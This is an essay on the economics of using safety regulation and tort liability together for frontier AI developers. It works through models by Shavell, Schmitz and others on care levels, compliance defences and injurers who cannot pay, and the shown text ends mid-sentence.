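# Safety Regulation and Tort Liability Together: The Economics for Frontier AI

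## Regulation, liability and government-approved risk levels

Governments have two main legal means of making dangerous activities safer. Under ex ante regulation, they set safety requirements before any harm occurs and enforce them whether or not harm follows. Under ex post liability, people who have been harmed sue whoever caused the harm, and a court can order that party to compensate them. Tort law determines when these suits succeed. Governments can also tax risky conduct or impose criminal penalties, but *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, ranks regulation and liability as the tools societies use most.

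Many industries face both safety regulation and tort liability, which economists call joint use. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists civil aviation, nuclear power, driving and food production as examples, and recommends joint use for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Joint use becomes contentious once a government has approved a developer's level of risk. If an accident then happens and the developer is sued, it can argue that it did everything the authorities asked.

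### The accident problem

Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate careless development with a hypothetical company that tests a powerful model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company would have kept the revenue from the finished model, but the machines' owners bear most of the loss. A company that weighs only its own costs and revenues will therefore take too little care, where care means money or effort spent to reduce the probability or size of harm.

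Economists write the problem with three quantities: *x* for spending on care, *p(x)* for the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* for the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that point the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Some invented figures show how this works, for an accident that would do $1 billion of damage:

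| Spending on care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3% | $30 million | $30 million |
| $4 million | 2% | $20 million | $24 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $20 million |
| $25 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $30 million |

Society does best when the developer spends $10 million on care. Spending more would cost more than it saves, so even the best outcome leaves a 1% chance of disaster. A developer that faces neither regulation nor liability considers only the first column and spends nothing.

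### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability makes an injurer pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A developer under this rule bears the full cost shown in the last column of the table, so it minimizes its own costs by spending $10 million on care. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care that a court requires. If the court sets due care at $10 million, a developer that spends that much owes no damages, while one that spends $4 million also faces $20 million in expected damages, so the developer again chooses to spend $10 million.

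Strict liability and negligence produce the same level of care when courts work perfectly. Under strict liability, a court need only measure the harm, but under negligence it must also determine how much care was right and how much the injurer took. The negligence standard leaves out anything a court cannot observe or judge, and Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives research and development as an example. This matters for AI because much of the possible spending on safety is research.

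The rules also differ in their effect on the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity a firm carries on, as distinct from how carefully. Suppose each model release has the costs in the table and earns the developer $15 million before those costs. Under negligence, the developer spends $10 million on due care, owes no damages and releases the model. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it does not release the model. That is the right outcome for society if $15 million is the whole benefit. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that AI development also brings large benefits to people who pay the developer nothing for them. In that case, strict liability could stop releases whose benefits to society exceed their costs.

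Frontier AI developers in the United States mostly face negligence liability. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and they rarely add to the list. Product liability, which mixes strict and negligence-like rules, would apply if courts classed AI models as products. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, most courts as of 2024 had declined to class software as a product unless it came inside a physical product.

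### Four grounds for choosing between regulation and liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared liability and regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they will be sued, and what each system costs to run.

A regulator that prescribes precautions has to know what they cost and how well they work. Firms generally know this better, which usually favours strict liability, since it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect a wide gap in information and technical skill between AI companies and their regulators. But they also warn that if companies judge their own risks, those most wrongly convinced that their models are safe will be the most eager to release them. The threat of damages will not restrain a company that expects no accident, whereas a rule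 that binds every developer applies whatever the company believes about its model.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when an injurer could not pay full damages for the harm it might cause. Economists call such an injurer judgment-proof, and the term can apply to rich companies as well as poor ones. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that even a large firm's capacity for harm is often great relative to its assets. A developer with $500 million could pay only half the damage in the table. Under strict liability, its cheapest choice falls from $10 million of care to $4 million, because it can lose only $500 million however bad the accident. Under negligence, it would still spend $10 million, because doing so frees it from all damages and costs less than the alternatives. A developer with only $200 million would minimise its costs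 by taking no care under either rule. A regulation that requires the $10 million precaution as a condition of operating does not depend on the developer's wealth in this way.

The third ground is suit probability, the chance that an injurer who causes harm is identified, sued and held liable. It can be low even when victims know they are injured. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, cites research in which only one in ten injuries from medical malpractice led to a lawsuit. Harm involving AI may be even harder to trace. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which developer's model it was.

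A one-in-five chance of being sued weakens the developer's incentive exactly as much as having only $200 million to pay a $1 billion claim. Courts could in principle correct for this by multiplying damages. Shavell shows that if only a fraction *q* of injurers pay for a harm *h*, damages of *h/q* restore the right incentive. In the example, that means $5 billion for $1 billion of harm. The remedy fails for the largest accidents, where the developer could not pay even the unmultiplied sum.

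Administrative costs count both for and against liability. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes that compensation alone could not justify the system, because ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so the case for liability must rest largely on the care it encourages. But the liability system incurs these costs only when harm occurs, while a regulator must inspect and enforce all the time, so liability saves on administration when accidents are rare.

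From these four grounds, Shavell concluded in his 1984 article that societies are broadly sensible to leave typical accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI resembles the regulated hazards because its possible harms are large and some would be hard to trace, but it changes so fast that regulators may understand it poorly. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to choose one. Using a formal model in 1983, Shavell found that using both generally works better than using either alone.

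### What it means to approve a risk level

An approved risk level is a level of risk, or a set of precautions meant to achieve it, that a government has set or ratified as acceptable. For frontier AI, a legislature might fix a maximum probability of some catastrophe. An agency might require every developer to test for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards against misuse, without putting a number on the remaining risk. It might require companies to get a license before training or releasing certain models. Or it might ratify a developer's own safety plan.

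These forms differ in how much the government has decided. An agency that compared every feasible precaution for a given model, and rejected some as too costly, has judged how much safety is right. An agency that checked whether a developer had a plan and followed it has judged much less, though the developer may call either result approval.

An agency that approves the $4 million precaution in the table accepts a remaining 2% chance of a $1 billion accident, which is double the best level. It might do so because it did not know about the $10 million precaution, because that precaution did not exist when it wrote the rule, or because of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. Approval does not determine who pays if the accident happens. The law can settle that in three ways.

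Liability can continue unchanged after the government approves a risk level. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident regardless of the approval. Under negligence, the court decides for itself what due care required. If it decides that due care required spending $10 million, a developer that spent only $4 million is found negligent.

Approval can instead count as evidence of reasonable care. The jury then weighs the developer's evidence that it met the official standard against the victims' argument that it should have done more. The more often juries side with the developer, the weaker its incentive to do more than the standard requires. In the example, a developer with enough assets to pay in full will still spend $10 million unless its chance of losing in court after complying at $4 million is below 30%. A developer with only $500 million to lose will stop at $4 million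 if that chance is below 60%.

Lastly, approval can end the claim. Tort law may include a compliance defence, which lets a defendant defeat a damages claim by proving that it met the regulatory standard. Federal law can also preempt state law, including state tort claims. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) describes two Supreme Court preemption decisions from 2011. In one, the Court held that the federal vaccine statute expressly bars all state claims that a vaccine is defectively designed. In the other, it allowed a design claim about a car seatbelt to go ahead, although a federal regulation had let manufacturers choose the type of belt at issue. When a compliance defence or preemption ends the claim, the prospect of damages no longer gives the developer a reason to spend more than $4 million, and the victims bear the loss.

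### The American default

When a legislature has not specified how compliance with a safety statute affects liability, American courts treat breach and compliance differently. Breach of a safety statute is normally negligence in itself ("negligence per se"). Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), this holds if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that occurred and the victim belongs to the class of people it protects. A defendant may be excused, for example, if it took reasonable care in trying to comply or if compliance would have created a greater danger. The Restatements are summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and many courts follow them.

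Compliance with a regulation, by contrast, does not by itself excuse a defendant from liability. The rule goes back to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, an 1892 case about an accident at a railway crossing. The Supreme Court reasoned that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could determine in advance what ordinary care would require at every crossing. Section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts made this a general rule: a defendant that complied can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability, a product that violates a safety rule is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. Courts take compliance into account, but a compliant product may still be defective.

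De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, give a numerical example of the asymmetry. If the regulatory standard is 40, an injurer whose precautions reached only 39 is automatically negligent, but one whose precautions reached 40 may still be found negligent because the court may require 50. They find similar results in most European legal systems, although German and Portuguese courts only presume fault from a breach and let the defendant rebut the presumption.

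A 2003 fire that killed sixteen people at a Nashville nursing home shows how the gap between 40 and 50 can affect a defendant. The building had no sprinklers, but no federal, state or local rule required them, and state inspectors had found it in full compliance with the fire code a few months earlier. Thirty-two victims sued, and the owner settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial, according to Ausness, Barfield and colleagues (2008) in *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules*. They think it unjust that a defendant can comply with regulations and still be held liable, and they want a stronger compliance defence.

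The default is less rigid than the Nashville case suggests. Geistfeld argues that the effect of compliance depends on what the regulators considered. If they addressed only one of a product's risks, their rule is a minimum, and a court can require more care because of the other risks. If they weighed all the relevant risks and rejected a precaution as too costly, a court that respects their judgment should dismiss a claim that the defendant ought to have taken it. Section 288C allows for this, because a comment to it lets a judge accept the official standard as sufficient when a case has no special features. On Geistfeld's reasoning, a developer whose licence dealt only with biological weapons could not rely on it after its model hacked a bank. The developer would have a much better defence if the agency had also examined that risk and rejected the safeguard that the victims proposed.

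Congress has sometimes written the default into a statute through a savings clause, a provision that other law continues to apply. Under the savings clause in the 1966 vehicle safety act, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from liability at common law. The clause protects victims only partly, because it does not preserve state tort claims that conflict with the federal rules, as the Arizona Court of Appeals (2005) explained, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Geier v. American Honda*.

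Under the default, then, a frontier developer with an approved risk level could still be held liable by a court that demands more care. It is less certain how much more care the developer would take in response. In the example, a developer with ample assets that expects the court to insist on $10 million of care will spend $10 million. One with $200 million in assets will stay at the approved $4 million, because staying there adds only $4 million in expected damages, while moving up would cost another $6 million. Real developers also have to guess whether anyone will trace the harm to them and how a jury will treat the approval. The question is whether keeping liability after a government has approved a risk level makes developers invest in safety beyond what the approval alone would achieve.

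## Formal models of using regulation and liability together

Whether a firm takes more care than a regulator requires depends on how much it expects to pay after an accident and how much another dollar of care would reduce the risk. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, used these quantities to compare regulation alone, liability alone and joint use. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, knew of only one other paper that had tried to show formally why joint use could work better than either alone.

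### Shavell's model

Shavell considers many firms that differ only in the harm *h* that an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own *h*, and each extra dollar spent on care reduces the probability of an accident by less than the one before. If *x* is again spending on care and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, the level of care that is best for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, so firms with a higher *h* should spend more on care.

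Under liability alone, victims of an accident sue successfully with probability *q*, and a firm cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. The firm therefore minimises

*x + p(x)·q·min{h, y}*

where min{*h*, *y*} is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The product *q*·min{*h*, *y*} is the payment the firm expects to make if it causes an accident. This expression has the same form as society's, with the expected payment in place of the harm, so the firm takes the care that would be right for a smaller accident. A firm that could do $100,000 of harm, has $70,000 in assets and faces a 65% chance of suit behaves as if an accident would do $45,500 of harm. Its care is too low unless suit is certain and its assets cover the harm. But more dangerous firms still take more care than safer ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

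The formula assumes strict liability. Shavell notes that a negligence rule would not change the character of his results, although a firm might then meet the standard of due care so that it owes no damages.

Under regulation alone, the regulator knows how harm varies across the industry but not how much harm each firm could cause. It must therefore set one standard *s* for every firm, chosen to minimise *s + p(s)E(h)*, where *E(h)* is the average harm. The best standard is the right level of care for a firm whose potential harm is average, so safer firms have to spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little. But care no longer depends on a firm's assets or its chance of being sued.

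When regulation and liability are used together, each firm takes the care that the standard requires or the care that liability induces, whichever is greater. If the regulator lowers the standard, firms that liability already pushes above it do not change their care, and only the lower-risk firms reduce theirs. The regulator should therefore choose the standard with those lower-risk firms in mind. Shavell shows that the best standard under joint use is the care that would be right for the average firm among those the standard constrains. It is lower than the best standard for regulation alone, but higher than the care that would be right for the lowest-risk firm.

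Liability alone is best when firms that cause harm are certain to be sued and could pay for the worst accident they might cause, because each firm then chooses exactly the right level of care. Regulation alone is enough when firms have so few assets, or are so unlikely to be sued, that liability would push none of them above the regulatory standard. Between these extremes, using both gives the lowest social cost. A government that could use only one should prefer regulation where firms expect to pay for little of the harm they cause or are very similar, and liability where they expect to pay for most of it and differ widely.

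When regulation is used alone, the regulator needs to know only the average harm to set the standard. If firms also face liability, the regulator must know their assets and their chance of being sued as well, because these determine which firms will take more care than the standard requires.

### Shavell's numerical example

Shavell illustrates the model with the accident probability *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)*, where *x* is spending on care, so each dollar of care removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk. The harm *h* that a firm's accident would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with equal numbers of firms at each level. The best level of care for a firm is then *10·ln(0.1h)*, which is $69 for the least dangerous firm and $92 for the most dangerous. The average harm is $55,000, so the best standard for regulation alone is $86.12.

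He considers three combinations of assets and suit probability. The table gives his best joint standards and the average cost per firm of care and expected harm, calculated from his formulas.

| Assets and suit probability | Largest expected payment | Cost: regulation alone | Cost: liability alone | Best joint standard | Cost: joint use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000, 90% | $72,000 | $96.13 | $94.73 | $70 | $94.73 |
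| $70,000, 65% | $45,500 | $96.13 | $96.17 | $76 | $96.04 |
| $60,000, 50% | $30,000 | $96.13 | $99.44 | $86.12 | $96.13 |

Where firms have $80,000, adding the $70 standard to liability affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, and it saves about a tenth of a cent per firm. Where firms have $60,000, adding liability to regulation doesn't change how much care firms take, because the best joint standard is the same as the standalone standard and every firm takes exactly the care it requires.

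Firms with $70,000 gain the most from joint use compared with the better of the two single instruments. Shavell reports that liability alone beats regulation alone for these firms, but his formulas put regulation slightly ahead. Joint use beats regulation alone by only about eight cents per firm, and the model leaves out administrative costs. Shavell suggests elsewhere that running the liability system might cost $200 per accident. At these firms' accident rate under joint use, that is nearly seven cents per firm, which would use up most of the gain.

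### When liability raises care above an approved level

The model also yields a test for whether liability adds anything to a standard that is already in place. Suppose a firm is spending exactly the approved amount, *s*. Another dollar of care would lower the probability of an accident by −*p′(s)*, where *p′(s)* is the slope of the probability curve at *s*. That would save the firm −*p′(s)*·*q*·min{*h*, *y*} in expected payments. The firm will spend the dollar only if it saves more than a dollar, which means that

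*q·min{h, y} > −1/p′(s)*.

The right-hand side is the marginal cost of preventing one accident when care is at the approved level. Liability therefore raises care above that level only if the firm expects an accident to cost it more than preventing one would.

The regulator sets the standard at $86.12 because the marginal cost of preventing an accident there equals the average harm, $55,000. So when a regulator has set the best standalone standard, liability leads a firm to take more care only if its expected payment exceeds the average harm in the industry.

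Firms with $80,000 in assets can pass this test. They can expect to pay as much as $72,000, and those that could do more than about $61,000 of harm will spend more than $86.12. Firms with $70,000 in assets all fail, because none of them expects to pay more than $45,500. If the regulator leaves the standard at $86.12, adding liability doesn't change what these firms do. If it lowers the standard to $76, the marginal cost of preventing an accident drops to about $20,000, and liability leads every firm that could do more than about $31,000 of harm to spend more than the standard requires. None of them spends more than $84.23, so the most dangerous firms take less care than they did under the stricter standard. Joint use is still better overall because the safer firms waste less money.

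The same calculation applies to the frontier developer in the earlier example. Moving from the approved $4 million of care to $10 million costs $6 million and lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point. Under strict liability, the developer will do this only if it expects to pay more than $600 million per accident. If the government had approved $10 million of care instead, the next step would cost $15 million and lower the probability by half a percentage point. The developer would take that step only if it expected to pay more than $3 billion per accident, even though an accident would do only $1 billion of harm.

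Liability thus adds most where a developer can meet the approved level without taking some cheap precautions. If someone discovers a better safeguard after the approval, preventing an accident costs less, and a developer that had no reason to exceed the standard may now have one.

### When the regulator knows something that firms do not

In the basic model, firms know their own risks and the regulator does not. Shavell's extension gives each side some information the other lacks. The harm from an accident is now *h₁ + h₂*. Only the firm knows *h₁*, which depends on its circumstances, and only the regulator knows *h₂*, which is the same for all firms. Firms know the range of values *h₂* might take and act on the basis of that range. Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot tell them the true value, because some knowledge about risk is too complex or technical to pass on.

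A firm's care under liability then depends on what it believes about *h₂*, while the regulator can adjust its standard to the true value. In Shavell's example, *h₁* ranges from $0 to $90,000 and *h₂* is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of being sued.

If *h₂* is really $20,000, firms underestimate the danger, and the safest firm spends $68 under liability when it should spend $76. The best joint standard is $81, which raises the care of firms whose own component of harm is below about $27,000. If *h₂* is $10,000, the best joint standard is $70. If *h₂* is $0, firms already take more than enough care under liability because they fear a harm that does not exist, so the regulator should require nothing. The best standard under regulation alone would be between $84.12 and $87.80, depending on *h₂*, but Shavell finds that liability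 alone would cost less than any of these standards.

A government might have knowledge of this kind about frontier AI, such as classified intelligence about groups trying to misuse models. A standard could then correct a misjudgement that liability leaves in place. But the extension assumes the regulator knows the common part of the risk exactly. Where developers understand the risk better than their regulators, as van der Merwe and colleagues expect, the basic model fits better.

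### Higher damages and differences in wealth

Schmitz objects that Shavell's case for joint use depends on courts repeatedly making the same mistake. He assumes instead that courts raise damages to *h/q* to compensate for injurers who escape liability, and that all firms have the same assets. Under these assumptions, using both instruments is never better than using the better one alone.

This is because damages of *h/q* make a firm's expected payment equal the full harm as long as the harm is no more than *qy*. Every firm within that limit takes exactly the right care. Firms that could do more harm all take the same care as each other, because they expect to lose *qy* whatever the harm. A standard below that shared level of care would leave liability some influence, but it would constrain only firms that were already taking the right care. A higher standard would affect the more dangerous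 firms, but it would exceed the care that liability can induce from anyone, so liability would be redundant.

In Shavell's example, if courts can raise damages, the government should use only one instrument for each group of firms. For the firms with $70,000, raising damages to *h*/0.65 makes liability alone cost $95.56 per firm, less than the $96.04 cost of joint use with ordinary damages. For the firms with $60,000, liability alone costs $98.11 even with doubled damages, so regulation alone remains best at $96.13.

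Schmitz's objection depends on the assumption that courts will multiply damages, and to do so correctly they would need to know how often injurers escape liability. Shavell's argument still holds where courts award damages no greater than the harm.

Schmitz also gives a reason for joint use that does not depend on courts' errors. Suppose some firms are too poor for liability to control them well, while others are rich enough to pay for most accidents. If the proportion of poor firms is large enough, joint use has a lower total cost than regulation or liability alone. The standard controls the poor firms, and liability leads the more dangerous rich firms to take more care than the standard requires. The best standard is lower than it would be under regulation alone, because a high standard forces the safer rich firms to spend too much.

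Suppose that half the firms in Shavell's example have $60,000 and half have $200,000, that all face a 50% chance of being sued, and that courts double the damages. Regulation alone then costs an average of $96.13 per firm, and liability alone costs $96.37. Using both, with a standard of $84.59, costs $95.84.

A regulator that could observe wealth would do even better by applying the $86.12 standard only to the poor firms and leaving the rich ones to liability. The average cost would fall to $95.37, and no firm would face both instruments. Schmitz notes that this rule might be unacceptable because it arguably violates equal protection. His case for joint use therefore applies when a government must hold rich and poor firms to the same standard.

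### Uncertainty about what courts will require

The other paper Schmitz had in mind was *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990). In its model, victims always sue and firms can always pay, but firms do not know how much care a court will demand under negligence. The paper finds that this uncertainty distorts firms' choices and that regulation can correct the distortion.

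Their working paper of the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), explains how. Let *A(x)* be the expected harm when a firm spends *x* on care, and let *R(x)* be the firm's estimate of the probability that a court would find this care inadequate. The firm minimises *x + A(x)R(x)*. Another dollar of care saves it money in two ways. It reduces the expected harm, which the firm pays for if a court finds it negligent, and it makes that finding less likely. Kolstad and colleagues call these savings the injury effect and the liability effect.

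The injury effect on its own gives firms too little reason to take care, because a firm that has some chance of being found careful ignores part of the harm it would prevent. The liability effect pushes firms toward more care, because a little more care may spare the firm from paying any damages. If the firm is fairly sure what the court will require, the liability effect is strong and the firm takes too much care. If it has little idea, spending more on care barely changes its chance of winning, so it takes too little. It may also take too little if it expects courts to be lenient.

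Shavell's accident function can show the size of these effects. For a firm that could do $55,000 of harm, the best level of spending on care is $86.12. If the firm's beliefs about the court's standard follow a normal distribution centred on that figure, it spends about $87.55 when the standard deviation is $5 and about $83.29 when it is $20.

Kolstad and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the legal standard will be large for a new technology such as genetic engineering and small for familiar harms such as car accidents. Courts have little experience with frontier AI, so it is more like genetic engineering. A developer that does not know what a court will require may therefore underinvest in safety even if it has ample assets and expects victims to sue.

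In their model, a regulatory minimum improves the firm's level of care by changing its beliefs about what courts will require. The firm knows that no court will accept less care than the regulator requires, so it rules out the most lenient standards and considers the stricter ones more likely. It then takes more care, even if it was already above the minimum. In the example with a standard deviation of $20, a minimum of about $75.66 would raise the firm's spending from $83.29 to the ideal $86.12. A higher minimum would make it spend too much. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that a regulatory standard used alongside negligence liability should generally be below the best level of care. Where firms already take too much care, any minimum that alters their beliefs leads them to take even more.

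This result depends on how firms interpret the standard, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the standard rules out lenient verdicts and leaves the relative chances of the other verdicts unchanged. But a developer may take government approval as a sign that courts will probably accept the approved level of care. It would then worry less about a stricter verdict, so approval could lead it to take less care.

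Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also corrected the mathematics. They pointed out that a firm should consider the damages it expects to pay *if a court finds it negligent*, whereas Kolstad and colleagues had used the average over all cases. The two can differ because the facts that lead a court to demand more care may also mean that the accident was more likely or more harmful. For example, evidence that a model was unusually dangerous could raise both the damages and the precautions that a court thinks its developer should have taken. They show that the original equation holds if courts set damages at the harm expected before the accident instead of the actual harm, and if the probability of an accident does not depend on whatever makes the court's standard uncertain.

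Schmitz's more basic criticism is that regulation alone can always achieve the best outcome in this model, because the regulator knows the right level of care and only has to require it. The model shows why a government that relies on negligence might add regulation, but not why a government with a good regulator should keep liability.

### Victims who cannot be fully compensated

Damages cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury, so potential victims have a reason to protect themselves even when someone else would be liable. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) find that when victims can change their exposure to a risk, a negligence rule alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

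*Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) uses a simple example to show how partial compensation can weaken an injurer's incentive to take care. An injurer can prevent a fatal accident by spending 20, and the victim can prevent it by spending 40. If the accident happens, the injurer pays 100 to the victim's heirs. It would be cheapest for the injurer to take the precaution, and it would do so if it expected the victim not to. But the victim has an even stronger reason to prevent the accident, so the injurer may expect the victim to spend the 40. The injurer then saves its own 20 and pays no damages. Each may also rely on the other, in which case neither takes care and the victim dies.

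If money could repair the injury, compensation of slightly more than 60 would solve the problem. The victim's remaining loss would be less than the 40 it costs to avoid the accident, so the victim would stop taking precautions and the injurer would have to take them. This is impossible for deaths, where higher damages make the better outcome more likely but do not guarantee it. Regulation guarantees it by making the injurer take care whatever the victim does, although it may cost more to enforce.

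A similar problem could arise with AI. Hospitals will defend their networks against AI-assisted attacks whoever is liable, because damages cannot bring back patients who die during an outage. A developer that counts on those defences may spend less on preventing misuse of its model, even where prevention would cost less than defending thousands of hospitals.

In their 2019 article, D'Antoni and Tabbach find that regulation helps liability work better because it can allow courts to set a higher and more efficient standard of negligence. They also find that the regulatory standard should then be lower than the courts' standard. This matches how American courts treat breach of regulations and compliance with them by default.

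### Substitutes and complements

In Shavell's model, regulation and liability are substitutes in that a government that uses liability can require less through regulation, and complements in that using both can cost society less than using either alone. D'Antoni and Tabbach describe a closer kind of complementarity, in which regulation makes a stricter liability standard possible.

Much of the benefit of joint use can depend on whether the regulator lowers the standard when liability is added. For the firms with $80,000 in assets, adding liability to the standalone standard of $86.12 lowers the average cost from $96.13 to $95.79. Lowering the standard to $70 as well brings it down to $94.73. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore comes from relaxing the standard, which means many firms spend less on care than they did under regulation alone. For firms with $70,000 in assets, all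 of the improvement comes from relaxing the standard.

Shavell thinks that the law roughly follows this pattern, since most risky activities are subject to both regulation and liability, and people generally regard regulatory requirements as minimums. He is tentative about this because interest groups also shape the rules, and governments rarely choose them by explicitly weighing costs and benefits. A low standard may therefore be the result of lobbying rather than a plan to rely on liability for further precautions.

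The models offer limited support for ending liability when a firm complies. If a strict standard has made liability redundant, ending liability saves administrative costs and leaves care unchanged. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add that courts' errors can discourage valuable activity, which may justify protecting compliant firms from liability. But a standard designed to work alongside liability is too low to work on its own. If a government sets the $70 standard for firms with $80,000 and then lets compliance defeat every claim, all the firms will spend only $70, and the average cost will rise from $94.73 to $120.15. Under the $86.12 standard, the same change would raise the average cost by only 34 cents. A legislature would therefore need to know, before making approval a defence, whether the regulator had set the approved level assuming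 that developers would remain liable.

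## Formal models of injurers who cannot pay

In Shavell's joint-use model, firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) finds that such injurers also tend to engage in risky activities too often and buy too little insurance. Under a negligence rule, a poor injurer either takes due care or falls well short of it. A regulatory minimum set below due care can sometimes lead such an injurer to take due care.

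### Effects on care and activity

Shavell's accident function, *p(x) = e^(−0.1x)*, again shows the size of these effects. If an accident would do $10,000 of harm, the best level of care is $69.1, which leaves a 0.1% chance of an accident and $10 of expected harm, for a total cost to society of $79.1. Assume courts set due care at that level.

Under strict liability, a firm whose assets *y* are $3,000 spends $57.0 on care, and one with $100 spends $23.0.

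Under negligence, the firm can instead spend $69.1 on due care and owe nothing. A firm with $5,000 would spend $62.1 under strict liability and expect to pay another $10 in damages, for a total of $72.1, so under negligence it saves money by taking due care. The firm with $3,000 does not, because spending $57.0 and expecting to pay $10 costs it only $67.0. Firms take due care if they have more than about $3,679, or 37% of the harm. Shavell credits Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) with analysing this advantage of negligence when injurers care only about their average costs and cannot buy insurance. Shavell's own model also covers injurers who dislike risk.

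Limited assets also distort the activity level. Under strict liability, the firm with $3,000 expects its activity to cost it $67.0, but the cost to society is $90.4, because victims bear most of the $33.3 of expected harm. If the activity earns the firm $75, the firm goes ahead even though the cost to society exceeds the earnings. Negligence does not solve this problem, since a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the harm that remains. Shavell points out that safety regulation has the same weakness.

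### Why poor injurers buy little insurance

If an injurer with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of liability insurance, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. In the example, full insurance at a fair price would raise the costs of the firm with $3,000 from $67.0 to $79.1 under strict liability. A firm that cares only about average costs will therefore never choose to insure if its assets are less than the harm.

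People who dislike risk may still buy insurance. Shavell finds that they buy none below a critical level of assets and full cover above it, as long as the insurer can observe their care and adjust the premium. If the insurer cannot observe care, the critical level is higher, and people above it buy only partial cover, because full cover would leave them no reason to be careful and the premium would reflect that.

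Under negligence, nobody in Shavell's model buys insurance, because taking due care costs less than a premium covering the harm caused by carelessness. He notes that people who dislike risk might buy it if they were unsure how a court would judge their care.

### Limited assets and a low chance of suit

In the earlier examples, a low chance of being sued weakened a firm's incentives in the same way as limited assets. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) shows that this equivalence is a special case, which holds when care affects only the probability of an accident and does not use up the assets available to victims.

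When care reduces the size of the harm, a lower chance of suit and limited assets affect care differently. A lower chance of suit reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, so care falls gradually. Limited assets reduce only the payments that would exceed them, and the firm takes either the right level of care or none.

Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening whatever a firm does, but a $20 containment system would reduce the harm from $10,000 to $3,000. Under strict liability, a firm with $4,000 could pay for the smaller accident in full. It still does not buy the system, because it would expect to spend $50 with it ($20 for the system and $30 in damages) and to lose $40 without it (1% of its assets). Under negligence it buys the system, since spending $20 frees it from all damages.

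Limited assets and a low chance of suit can together lead a firm to skip a precaution that it would take if it faced only one of them. Under strict liability, a firm with $6,000 buys the system if victims are certain to sue, and a rich firm buys it even if victims sue only half the time. But a firm with $6,000 and a 50% chance of being sued does not buy it, because its expected cost is $35 with the system and $30 without it.

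Legislators can create either problem by capping damages, which has the same effect as a shortage of assets, or by setting a short deadline for claims, which lowers the chance of suit.

### How a low regulatory floor can produce full due care

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci use the all-or-nothing response to negligence to explain why a regulator might require less care than courts do. Their argument is algebraic, but the firm with $3,000 can illustrate each step.

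If the firm in this example spends nothing on care, an accident is certain and the firm loses everything. As it spends more, its expected total cost falls until it reaches $67.0, at $57.0 of care. Beyond that point, another dollar of care saves the firm less than a dollar in expected damages, so its total cost rises, to about $72.1 just below due care. At due care, $69.1, the firm no longer owes damages and its total cost drops to $69.1. The firm therefore spends $57.0 on care, because its expected total cost is about $2 lower there than at due care.

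Now suppose a regulator sets a minimum level of care, or floor. With a floor of $60, a firm that only meets it expects to pay another $7.4 in damages. The total of $67.4 is below the $69.1 cost of due care, so the firm would stay at the floor. With a floor of $64.2, expected damages are $4.9 and the total equals the cost of due care. Any higher floor makes due care the firm's cheapest choice, even though the regulator has not required it.

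For a floor *s* and due care *x\**, the firm moves up to due care if

*p(s)y > x\* − s*.

The left-hand side is the damages the firm expects to pay if it stops at the floor, and the right-hand side is the extra cost of due care. In Shavell's joint-use model, a firm above the floor weighs each additional dollar of care against the damages that dollar saves, whereas here the firm weighs the full cost of moving from the floor to due care against the benefit of owing nothing.

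The regulator does not need to know exactly how much care is right. For the firm with $3,000, any floor between $64.2 and $69.1 leads to the best outcome. The range shrinks quickly as the firm's assets fall:

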